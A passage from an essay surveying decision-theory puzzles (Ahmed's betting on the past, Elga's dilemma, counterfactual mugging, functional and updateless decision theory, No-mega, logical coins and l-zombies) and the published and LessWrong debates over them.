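| Suzie lowers her hand | +$1 | −$10 |

Suzie can't affect what happened in 10 million BC. If c is her credence in P, a causal decision theorist values raising her hand at $11 × c − $1 and lowering it at $11 × c − $10, so raising it is $9 better whatever c is. But Suzie is certain of determinism. If she raises her hand, the past did not determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. CDT therefore recommends the bet she is sure to lose, while EDT recommends the one she is sure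 to win.

Ahmed accepts that the +$10 and −$10 can't happen, but says that a causal decision theorist can't cross them out and just compare −$1 with +$1. She uses the same credence in P for both acts, so she has to give some weight to raising her hand when P is true. If she used the probability of P given each act instead, she would be following EDT.

The bet has the structure of Newcomb's problem with a perfect Predictor, where some causal decision theorists are content to take both boxes. Ahmed says the corresponding choice is harder to accept here. Everyone he asked, in seminars and pubs, thought Suzie should lower her hand, including the causal decision theorists, who insisted that their theory agreed. The case is also harder to dismiss as science fiction, because Suzie only has to believe in determinism, not in a supernatural being.

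She also can't be a simulation whose choice sets the forecast, because there is no forecast. Billy can offer the bets without any idea whether P is true, and settle them after watching her hand. The past matches her choice perfectly without any simulation, so Neal's defence of CDT against near-perfect Predictors doesn't help here.

### Elga's dilemma

Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) paired "Betting on the Past" with a second case, "Betting on the Laws". Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021) adapts both cases to show that the problem is not limited to any particular version of CDT.

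In Elga's first case, your evidence favours a deterministic theory of physics, D, and you care only about endorsing truths and denying falsehoods. You endorse D by raising your hand and deny it by not raising it. You get 1 if you are right and 0 if wrong. It seems obvious that you should endorse a theory you think is probably true.

The second case involves the same acts and the same theory but different prizes. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that you now raise your hand. You get a large prize M if H is true, and a small prize T for not raising your hand:

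| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| You raise your hand | M | 0 |
| You don't raise your hand | M + T | T |

If M is $1,000,000 and T is $1,000, these are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, and raising your hand corresponds to taking one box. A causal decision theorist should keep her hand down, since she can't influence the state of the world in 1900.

Elga proves that no theory of a very broad kind gives both answers. These theories value an act by supposing that you perform it, working out how probable everything is on that supposition, and averaging the outcomes. EDT and the standard versions of CDT all do this, though they suppose in different ways. The proof comes down to a chain of comparisons:

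1. If you raise your hand and D is true, H must be true. So on the supposition that you raise it, D is no more probable than H.
2. To recommend keeping your hand down in the second case however small T is, a theory must make H at least as probable on the supposition that you keep it down as on the supposition that you raise it.
3. If you keep your hand down and H is true, D must be false. So on that supposition, H is no more probable than the falsity of D.

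So D is no more probable if you raise your hand than not-D is if you don't. Endorsing D is therefore worth no more than denying it, and the theory can't recommend endorsing D in the first case.

EDT avoids the contradiction by recommending that you raise your hand in both cases. The version of CDT that Ahmed uses gives the causal answer in the second case but gets the first one wrong. It relies on David Lewis's account of what would have happened if you had acted differently, which says that the past would have been the same until shortly before your act, when a small violation of the actual laws would have made the difference. Suppose you are 99% sure of D, a law of nature, and think you are as likely to raise your hand as not. Endorsing D is worth 0.495, the probability that D is true and you will raise your hand. If D is true and you will raise your hand, then D would have failed if you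 had kept your hand down, so denying D would have won. Adding the 1% chance that D is false anyway makes denying it worth 0.505, so this theory recommends betting against D.

Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, traces the problem to CDT's rule that you hold fixed whatever you can't influence. You can't influence the past or the laws of nature, but if the laws are deterministic, the two together entail what you will do. You can't hold both fixed and still compare different acts.

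### Ways out for the causal decision theorist

One way out is to suppose, as several philosophers argue, that if you had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past slightly different. A theory that used this kind of supposition would recommend endorsing D in the first case and raising your hand in the second, and following it would also save Suzie's dollar. But it would be hard to call the theory causal unless your act really influences the past. Ahmed considers a view on which it does, because the view counts anything you could use as a means of control as a cause. He finds it incredible that everything we do would then help cause the distant events that determined it.

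*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* explores a more limited version of the same idea. It distinguishes large-scale facts about the past, such as whether a dinosaur kicked a particular stone, from microscopic ones, such as the quantum state of a photon that hit the dinosaur's tail. We cannot alter the large-scale facts, but many microscopic pasts may be consistent with them, and our choices might help select one. Elga's H concerns the complete state of the world in 1900, including the microscopic facts, so on this view you could not be certain that your act has no influence on it. Aaronson says he remains sceptical of this picture.

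Other philosophers let the laws vary instead. If laws only summarise everything that happens, they summarise your act too, so you might have a little influence over them. But that hardly helps if it leads you to bet against a theory you believe. Williamson and Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, aim to keep the causal decision theorist "on the right side of the laws". One strategy they consider is to hold both the past and the laws fixed and reason about impossible worlds in which you still act differently.

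James Joyce, another defender of CDT, denies that Suzie's bet raises a problem for it. If determinism is true, one of her options is impossible, though she doesn't know which, so he thinks CDT's recommendation should depend only on what happens if determinism is false. This protects CDT, but the theory then gives a convinced determinist very little advice.

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies to Elga. She treats the laws as a Predictor and points out that your credence about its forecast changes as you deliberate. In her example, a reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she foresaw you staying there, or $15 in Secaucus if she foresaw you going there. If you start 75% sure that you will stay, staying is worth $7.50 to a causal decision theorist and going is worth $3.75. As you lean towards staying, you become surer that the money is in Hoboken, until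 staying is worth the full $10.

A second predictor makes a different offer. She has put $20 in your bank account if she predicted that you would stay, and you can collect another $5 by going to Secaucus. This is a Newcomb problem, so under CDT you should go. As you set off, you become more confident that the $20 isn't there. You could start both problems with the same credences, stay in the first and go in the second, and each time end up with credences that make your choice the right one.

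Fusco argues that Elga's proof does not account for this possibility. The proof shows that no single set of credences can support both causal answers, but the two cases offer different prizes, so an agent who starts with the same credences in both may end up with different ones in each. Combining the two bets creates a new problem because their prizes add up. If you get $1,000 for keeping your hand down and $2,000 for judging D correctly, keeping your hand down no longer dominates, so CDT can recommend raising it.

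Her observation about deliberation is right, but it doesn't seem to be enough. On Lewis's account, denying D in Elga's first case is still worth more than endorsing it, however sure you become that you will endorse it. If you are certain that you will raise your hand and 99% sure of D, endorsing D is worth 0.99 and denying it is worth 1. Keeping the laws fixed instead gets the first case right, but it implies that you should raise your hand in the second, however sure you are that you won't. To get the causal answer in both cases, you still need to let the past vary in the first and the laws vary in the second. Elga mentions a theory of this kind as worth exploring, but says it isn't obvious how it would determine which to vary in general, especially for bets that combine the two. Fusco leaves open how supposition works beyond a few minimal requirements.

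### Whether chancy laws remove the difficulty

A physicist might dismiss all this because the world isn't deterministic. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* calls physical indeterminism about as settled as evolution, given the experiments that followed the physicist John Bell's work in the 1960s. Pilot-wave theory is still deterministic, but only because it moves all the randomness back to the beginning of time. Elga's proof requires somebody whose evidence favours a deterministic theory, so it may not apply to people who are familiar with the physics.

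Ahmed's argument, however, can do without determinism. Suppose the laws are chancy and Q describes some past state of the world. Suzie thinks Q is 20% likely if she raises her hand and 80% likely if she lowers it. Billy now offers smaller prizes:

| | Q is true | Q is false | Average given the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzie raises her hand | +$3 | −$1 | −$0.20 |
| Suzie lowers her hand | +$1 | −$3 | +$0.20 |

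Raising her hand is $2 better whether or not Q is true, so CDT recommends it. But on average, people who raise their hands lose 20 cents and people who lower them gain 20 cents. Any top prize between $1 and $4 would produce the same conflict, provided Billy changes the largest loss to match. If the laws tied her act to the past only 60% of the time, the prize would have to be between $1 and $1.50. The conflict therefore still arises under chancy laws, but for a narrower range of bets.

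They also make CDT's advice much easier to defend. Everybody in Ahmed's seminars rejected the first bet because it meant a certain loss, which Suzie no longer faces. Her problem is now like a Newcomb problem with a Predictor that is right 80% of the time and simulates nobody, and many people are comfortable taking both boxes in that case. Someone who agrees with Neal about the town of Norwegians and Italians can say that Suzie should raise her hand here too.

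EDT's recommendation depends largely on what Suzie knows about her own chances. Suppose, for example, that the past gave her an 80% chance of lowering her hand if Q is true, and an 80% chance of raising it if Q is false. She is then like someone in one of Neal's two groups who doesn't yet know which group she is in. If she learned her chance, she would know whether Q was true, her act would give her no further evidence about it, and EDT, like CDT, would recommend that she raise her hand.

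A causal decision theorist could still restrict CDT to agents whose choices the past leaves open. Ahmed replies that any evidence for determinism, or for chancy laws like these, would then be evidence that CDT doesn't apply to us. The conflict would disappear only if the past left Suzie's choice completely open. If she had an even chance of raising her hand whatever had happened before, her act would be no evidence about Q, and she should raise it according to both theories.

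## The view that neither belief should change the choice

Updateless choice and functional decision theory both recommend paying in counterfactual mugging, because paying is the better policy when judged before the coin is tossed. They recommend this whether or not you might be simulated, and whatever kind of coin the Predictor tosses. On this view, someone who pays because she might be a simulation, or because she cares about a winner in another branch, chooses correctly but doesn't need either reason to pay.

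### What functional decision theory does with an observation

An agent who follows CDT or EDT rules out every possibility that conflicts with what she observes. Yudkowsky and Soares instead treat the observation as an input to the agent's decision function. The agent asks what would happen if the function gave each possible output for that input, and she may have to consider situations in which she would have observed something else.

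Take Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes and a Predictor that is right 99% of the time. It fills the large box only if it expects you to leave the $1,000 when you see that both boxes are full. You look, and both are full. Under functional decision theory, the expected values are:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

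The last term in each sum covers the cases where the large box is empty and you take both. A functional decision theorist therefore leaves the $1,000 behind, even though she can see the million and even if she is sure nobody is simulating her.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this problem is the same as one of Derek Parfit's, where their answer is more popular. You are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to the city only if she expects you to pay her $1,000 when you get there. She can tell with 99% accuracy whether you are lying. Once you are safe, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money, so people who follow them can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to how the two stories are told.

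In counterfactual mugging, a functional decision theorist who hears "tails" supposes that her function outputs "pay" for that input. The Predictor's forecast after heads depends on the same output, but the coin flip doesn't, so she keeps the probability of heads at one half and calculates that paying has an expected value of $4,950.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) sorts decision theories into six types by how they evaluate an option (evidentially, causally or functionally) and whether they first condition on what the agent has observed. A functional decision theorist pays because she doesn't update on seeing tails. If she did, she would refuse, because no output of her function could then bring in $10,000. How a theory evaluates options matters in other problems. For example, updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem but defects in a prisoner's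 dilemma, where updateless EDT cooperates.

### The policy you would endorse in advance

In 2019, Chris Leong asked on LessWrong why anybody should pay after seeing tails. Leong agreed that you should commit to paying if you hear about the game in time. But in Nesov's story you made no commitment, and Leong thinks those who favor paying need to explain why you should act as though you had made one. In Newcomb's problem, if you act like someone who committed to taking one box, you will probably get the million, but in counterfactual mugging, acting like someone who committed to paying only loses you $100.

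Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, replied that asking which decision rule is correct is partly asking how we want ourselves to decide in future. Demski would now rather be someone who pays, and counts it against a rule if following it means committing to one act beforehand and then doing another. If your preferences stay the same, learning something you had already allowed for shouldn't change your view of what to do in that case. You might set out for a shop and turn back on learning that it is closed, but it would be odd to plan on going even if it was closed and then turn back because it was. A causal decision theorist does something similar when she wants her future self to pay on tails and then, on tails, refuses.

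Yudkowsky and Soares add that an evidential decision theorist would sometimes pay to avoid information, although economists usually assume that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. If she faced two transparent boxes, she would pay for a blindfold, since she would take only one box if she couldn't see the contents. In counterfactual mugging, she would give up almost $4,950 in expectation to answer the Predictor before hearing how the coin fell. An updateless chooser has no reason to avoid information, because she already does what she would have committed to doing before learning it.

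She doesn't always hand over money, however. In a problem from Soares and Fallenstein, your house may have termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether it does sends you a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if there are no termites and you will pay, or there are termites and you won't. An evidential decision theorist who gets the letter pays, because paying would be proof that the house is sound. But people who pay have termites as often as people who refuse, and they lose $1,000 whenever their house is sound. Updateless choice and CDT both recommend refusing.

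Leong accepted this as a reason to become updateless before future muggings, but said that the hard case is the one already under way. The average taken before the coin toss includes worlds that you now know you aren't in. The objection is more vivid if the Predictor wants you to give up a hand, and would have saved your life had the coin landed heads. Demski suggested imagining someone who would risk great harm to save you because she trusts you to do the same for her. But that person exists, whereas the self who saw heads doesn't if the coin was deterministic.

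One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* compared the problem to an everyday raffle. A draw for $10,000 has two tickets left at $100 each. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. The reader asked whether you owe him $100. Another reader thought you did. A third pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to maintain, but none with the Predictor. Bob also spent $100, while the Predictor spent nothing.

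Demski thinks the usual defence of EDT is circular. If an evidential decision theorist asks which rule will serve her best in each situation once she is in it, she will choose EDT, because EDT already evaluates acts that way. If she asks which rule has the highest expected value as she sees things now, before any mugging, she will choose to be updateless. Demski regards the present estimate as the right one to use. But someone who has just heard "tails" also has a present estimate, and by that estimate paying loses $100. Demski would answer that a person who had already become updateless wouldn't see it that way. This is true, but it gives someone who hadn't become updateless no reason to pay.

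Philosophers were debating related questions before Nesov posed his problem. Yudkowsky and Soares list David Gauthier (1994) and Christopher Meacham (2010) among the writers whose ideas resemble theirs. Gauthier argued that it can be rational to carry out a plan that was worth adopting, even if another act would now serve you better. But he required that carrying out the plan leave you better off than if you had never adopted it. The hitchhiker who pays the driver passes this test, since she would otherwise have died, but someone who pays the Predictor after tails does not. Meacham's argument supports paying more strongly. He considered agents who do badly only because they can't bind themselves in advance, and doubted that this excuses their decision rule.

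### Whether payers come out ahead

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that a payer can profit however the coin lands if she can bet on the toss beforehand at even odds. She bets $5,050 on tails. If the coin lands heads, she loses the bet but collects $10,000, and if it lands tails, she wins the bet and hands over $100. Either way, she gains $4,950.

A refuser can't match this, because any bet at even odds adds as much on one result as it subtracts on the other. Her gains on heads and on tails therefore always sum to $0, while a payer's sum to $9,900. Whatever the refuser bets, a payer can bet so that she ends up $4,950 ahead of the refuser on both results.

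Leong replied that you can place this bet only if you know about the game beforehand, in which case you could just commit to paying. The bet also gives you no new reason to pay once the coin has landed. A payer who bet on tails has already won her $5,050, and she would be $100 richer if she now refused. The betting argument does answer the objection that the policy risks $100 for a prize that may never come, since a payer with access to fair bets can avoid that risk.

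Leong and the same participant independently thought of a second case, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which needs no bet. The Predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $100 whichever way it lands. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Your policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both results | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
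| Pay on heads only | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both results | $0 | $0 |

Suppose you see tails. What you would have done on heads has already settled whether you get the prize, so paying seems only to lose you $100. But if you would reason the same way on heads, you get nothing whichever way the coin lands, while someone who always pays is certain to gain $9,900. Leong took this as a counterexample to the principle that you should consider only possibilities consistent with what you know. That principle had been the main support for refusing to pay in the original problem.

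A critic answered that you can pay here without caring about a self who saw the other result. You and that self decide in much the same way, so if you pay on tails, you would almost certainly have paid on heads, and the Predictor will give you the $10,000 in the actual world. Evidential decision theorists can accept this reasoning too. In the original problem, nobody who sees tails gets any money, so you can consistently refuse to pay there and still pay in this version.

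Leong conceded the point and proposed charging $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that the two decisions would no longer be the same. This is unlikely to help, because the extra $100 is so small next to $10,000 that almost anybody who would pay $100 would also pay $200.

A better way to break the link is to suppose you already know what you would have done on the other result. Your act is then no evidence about the prize, and EDT recommends refusing. People who know themselves this well and follow EDT will refuse on both results and get nothing, while people who choose a policy in advance get $9,900. So the case shows that updating can cost you money for certain, but not that you should pay when all the money would have gone to somebody else.

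*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game with the same structure as counterfactual mugging but no coin-tossing Predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob, who is good at working out how she plays. Bob then states his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that any hidden card is high, and she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card. She loses an average of 50 cents with this policy, and 25 cents if she never shows a card.

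When Alice holds a low card, hiding it costs her 25 cents for the sake of a high card she didn't draw. Poker players routinely accept such costs, but they usually expect to play more hands, which gives even a causal decision theorist a reason to keep her habits hidden. If Alice will play only once, she has to believe that Bob can predict her without having watched her play, which makes him much more like Nesov's Predictor.

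### Criticism of functional decision theory

Most published criticism concerns functional decision theory, not updateless choice in general. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why he recommended major revisions to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper as a referee for a philosophy journal, which then rejected the paper. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, defends a later version of the theory with new counterexamples to CDT and EDT.

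Schwarz's main objection is that functional decision theory gives absurd advice about blackmail. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a blackmailer starts a program that will publish your secret, costing you $1,000,000, unless you send her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that you will pay. If there is a 0.09% chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying, so functional decision theorists refuse. They still refuse, and lose $1,000,000 to save $1,000, when the letter has arrived, the program is running, and they know that the blackmailer has misjudged them.

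Schwarz lowers the demand to one dollar and thinks it obvious that you should pay. He says that by then you can't choose not to be blackmailed. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) makes a similar complaint, that situations that never arose can lead the theory to recommend an act you know to be worse. Schwarz admits that this is a clash of judgements, and that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

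Defenders point out that functional decision theorists end up richer. Schwarz answers that this depends on whom you compare. Among people who have received the blackmail letter, those who pay do better, and among people looking at two full boxes, those who take both do better. Functional decision theorists do better on average only if you also count how rarely they receive such letters and how often they find full boxes. Likewise, in counterfactual mugging, refusers are $100 richer than payers among people who see tails, but payers are $4,950 richer on average over both results.

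Sjölander reaches a related conclusion with a different argument. He measures decision theories by the average utility agents would have if they followed them, and finds that this can't settle which is best without further assumptions. He proves that CDT does better than EDT if agents have correct beliefs about their situation and a theory affects their utility only through the acts it recommends. The second condition seems to fail in Newcomb's problem. If the Predictor fills the box after examining how you make decisions, the way you decide affects your wealth before you act. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is fair for an agent's wealth to depend on predictions of her acts, but unfair for it to depend on which theory she follows. A causal decision theorist can reply that there is no difference between the two in her case, since the Predictor leaves her box empty because her theory tells her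 to take both boxes.

Schwarz also describes a case in which he thinks functional decision theorists do worse than causal decision theorists. You are deciding whether to have children, and are sure that having them would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed the same theory as you. If functional decision theory recommended against having children, you might not exist, and you prefer a miserable life to none. The theory therefore recommends having them. A causal decision theorist would not have children and would be happier.

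If the aim is to build agents who do well, Schwarz would change what they want and leave their decision rule alone. A causal decision theorist who would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer will seldom be blackmailed. Similarly, one who took pride in acting as she would have promised to act could pay the Predictor after tails, if the pride was worth more than $100 to her. But she would be getting something for her money, which Nesov's problem excludes.

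A more technical difficulty is that the theory can ask you to imagine something mathematically impossible. A mathematical function can have only one output for a given input, so if yours in fact outputs "refuse", supposing that it outputs "pay" is like supposing that a sum has a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a good account of such suppositions their theory's main drawback compared with CDT. They take some comfort from the way mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible.

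Schwarz replies that when mathematicians suppose something impossible, they usually do so to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If your function recommended two boxes, it would then be as true that the opaque box would be full as that it would be empty. To avoid this, a theory has to specify which mathematical facts stay the same when you change one of them. For example, it has to specify whether a function that gave a different answer in this problem would also give different answers in others. If it would, you might choose an act here because of its advantages in another problem. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* also concentrates on this missing specification.

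An updateless chooser can avoid some of this trouble by evaluating policies evidentially, as long as she doesn't yet know which policy she will adopt. She would then calculate the $4,950 from ordinary conditional probabilities. But Schwarz's blackmail objection still applies to her, because it concerns ignoring what you have learned.

### A Predictor that rewards refusers

One of Nesov's readers invented No-mega, a being who is as trustworthy as the Predictor but rewards the opposite policy. No-mega describes counterfactual mugging to you without asking you to choose anything, and predicts what you would have done if the Predictor had asked you for $100 and you had never met No-mega. If you would have refused, you get $10,000, and if you would have paid, you get nothing.

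Suppose you are going to meet one of the two. Let n be the chance that it is No-mega. The policies are then worth:

- paying: (1 − n) × $4,950
- refusing: n × $10,000

Paying is the better policy only if n, the probability of meeting No-mega rather than the Predictor, is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. One reader calculated a threshold of 9/29, about 0.31, for a prize ten times the payment. If you are equally likely to meet No-mega or the Predictor, refusing is worth $5,000 on average and paying only $2,475, because No-mega always rewards refusers, while the Predictor rewards payers only after heads.

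Several readers dismissed the case because, in the story, you know that the Predictor exists and have no reason to believe in No-mega. They said that once the Predictor is standing in front of you, the chance of No-mega hardly matters. That is a good answer for someone who updates on what she sees, but she would also update on the coin. An updateless chooser can't use the Predictor's arrival to rule out having met No-mega instead, just as she can't use the announcement of tails to rule out heads. For her, n is the probability she would have given before either appeared. The reader who did the calculation concluded that the usual explanations of why updateless choosers pay are incomplete.

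Other readers suggested that for every No-mega there could be an opposite being, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid. If you have no reason to think one more likely than the other, their rewards cancel, and you should pay because of the Predictor's own offer. This is reasonable if your only evidence about such beings is Nesov's story. But it means that updateless choice recommends paying only if, by your earlier estimate, beings who reward refusers aren't too much more common than beings who reward payers.

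Yudkowsky and Soares's general reply to cases like this is that anyone can design a problem that punishes you for acting rationally in a different problem, so no decision theory is safe from such cases. However, after the coin lands heads, the Predictor itself behaves rather like No-mega. It asks you for nothing, and rewards or ignores you according to what you would have done in a situation you aren't in. To say that only No-mega is unfair, you need a way to tell when two situations belong to the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for a precise definition of fairness but don't have one.

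### When the coin is a mathematical fact

The Predictor can also use a logical coin. It tells you the 10,000th digit of pi is even and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, it would have given you $10,000, provided it had predicted that you would pay when told the digit was even. You can't work out the digit in your head, so before the announcement you would have thought odd and even equally likely. A policy of paying would then have seemed worth $4,950.

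With an ordinary coin, it is fairly clear what is unknown in this calculation, because nobody planning ahead can know how a future toss will land. But anybody with a computer could always have found the digit of pi. A reasoner with unlimited time would know the digit before she considered any policy, and she would refuse if it was even. So an updateless chooser has to decide how much mathematics to treat as unknown when she picks a policy.

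A case with smaller prizes shows that the answer can depend on exactly how she does this. The Predictor computes the number 2^65,536 and looks at its first digit. If the digit is even, it asks you for $10. If it is odd, it gives you $9, provided it predicts that you would have paid. The first digit is in fact 2. If you ignore this and treat odd and even as equally likely, paying is worth:

0.5 × $9 − 0.5 × $10 = −$0.50

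But the first digits of very large numbers of this kind tend to follow Benford's law, on which low digits are more common and an odd one comes up 60.89% of the time. On those odds, paying is worth:

0.6089 × $9 − 0.3911 × $10 = $1.57

You would refuse from one state of ignorance and pay from the other, although you don't know the first digit of 2^65,536 in either. You would also have to ask whether the Predictor would have offered this game if that digit had been odd. The Predictor's assurance doesn't settle that, because nobody can observe a world in which the digit is different.

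Even Demski thinks it sensible to refuse to pay when the fact is as easy as the first digit of pi. Suppose the Predictor says that it would have rewarded you if that digit were even. You knew that pi starts with 3 long before you thought about decision theory, so paying never looked like a good policy to you, or to whoever built or raised you. An updateless agent starts with some knowledge, and nobody who already knew the digit would have had a reason to design an agent that pays.

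Demski thinks there may be no right answer for the fifth digit, because it depends on what the agent started with. No agent reasons perfectly from the beginning, and one that refuses a few muggings before it learns to pay hasn't clearly been irrational, but it shouldn't go on refusing forever. Leong replied that Nesov's problem involves only one mugging, so this seems to permit refusing it. Demski answered that an agent with no history could reasonably do anything, but anyone who has learned enough to believe the Predictor has also had time to think about how to treat such offers.

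That reply works better for people who have read about counterfactual mugging than for the person in Nesov's story, who had never heard of it. *Embedded Agency* notes the same limit: updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation she might face. People can't do this, so "what you would have chosen in advance" often means what an improved version of you, who had considered the case, would have chosen, and there may be more than one way to improve you.

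*Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* argues that logical and physical coins differ less than they seem to. If the universe is deterministic, an ordinary coin could no more have landed heads than the digit that determines the logical coin could have been odd. You can't predict the ordinary coin because you lack information, and you can't predict the digit because you lack computing power. The post grants that we can describe a consistent world in which the ordinary coin landed the other way, but not one in which the digit is odd. However, the Predictor only needs to forecast how you would respond to being told that the digit is odd or even, and your response is well defined even if what you are told is impossible.

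With this in place, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma works for digits as well. The Predictor asks you for $100 whether the digit is odd or even, and rewards you if you would have paid had you been told the opposite. Always paying gets you $9,900 whatever the digit is, so you don't need to assign a probability to its being odd. You do need one in the one-sided mugging, because you pay on one result to gain on the other.

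### People whom nobody computes

Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, tried to make the simulation argument work even when the Predictor runs no simulation. Fallenstein's "l-zombie" (for "logical zombie") is a person who could have existed but doesn't. A program exists that would compute this person's thoughts, but nobody runs it. Unlike a philosophical zombie, an l-zombie has no brain.

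Suppose the coin lands heads, and the Predictor works out what you would do on tails without running a conscious copy of you. The version of you who hears "tails" is then an l-zombie. Her program is never run, but it still has an output, just as a sum has an answer before anyone adds it up, and that output determines whether the real you gets $10,000. If somebody did run the program, she would think, "I am conscious, so I exist, so the coin must have landed tails." You reason the same way when you hear "tails", but her conclusion would be false because the coin landed heads.

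Fallenstein prefers to let everybody reason "I think, therefore I am" rather than conclude that they are probably l-zombies. If the universe is small enough to leave most possible people uncomputed, anyone who refused to learn from their own experience would have to think they almost certainly didn't exist. L-zombies who conclude that they exist are wrong, but nobody experiences their mistakes, and those mistakes usually have no consequences. Counterfactual mugging is an exception, so Fallenstein holds that you should believe that you exist and that the coin fell tails, but choose as though you might be wrong.

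Fallenstein imagines a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing tails. It lands tails, and the Predictor lets you choose between creating a benevolent AI and destroying humanity. On heads, the Predictor would have created the AI if it predicted that you would choose destruction, and destroyed humanity if it predicted that you would choose the AI. A policy of choosing destruction saves humanity 999 times in 1,000, so Fallenstein chooses it. Fallenstein adds that you should be deeply sad about the choice, because a conscious person makes it only in the world that is about to end.

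In one variation, the Predictor tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned Alpha Centauri purple if it had landed heads. You have always known that the star isn't purple, so you would never have wanted to commit to destruction. Fallenstein once thought that you should choose the AI in this case, but later disagreed, partly because of l-zombies. If the coin had landed heads, you might never have been born, but your program would still have had an output. The argument therefore applies to cases that Demski's appeal to advance endorsement doesn't cover, since no earlier version of you existed to endorse anything.

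Readers objected that an l-zombie never thinks or says anything. If you are thinking, something is running you, so you can't be an l-zombie. Others doubted that a Predictor could work out your answer in detail without running you in some sense. If it couldn't, the l-zombie would be an ordinary simulated chooser, and the earlier argument would apply. A defender answered that a program has a definite output even if nobody runs it, just as pi has digits that nobody has computed.

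The defender is right about outputs, but that isn't enough to make a causal decision theorist pay. She pays only if she might be the chooser who determines the forecast. She has experiences and an l-zombie has none, so her credence in being one is zero. She therefore expects to lose $100 by paying, and refuses. To change her mind, Fallenstein has to persuade her to think of herself as the program rather than the person running it. Functional decision theorists already think this way, so l-zombies may help to explain their view, but they don't provide an independent reason to pay, as a conscious simulation would.

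Fallenstein's argument also assumes that you care about worlds you aren't in. One reader described a chooser who gives those worlds no weight and so keeps the money even under updateless choice. Fallenstein replied that a decision theory shouldn't dictate what you value, but expected to still care about the real world, at least somewhat, even as an l-zombie. Dai, who first stated updateless choice, was less sure. An updateless agent that copies itself cares about both copies equally, but each copy of a typical selfish human would favour itself. Dai suspected that this selfishness also explains why people want to refuse to pay after tails. Until we know whether the selfishness is a mistake, Dai thought, it is hard to argue that updateless choice gets counterfactual mugging right.
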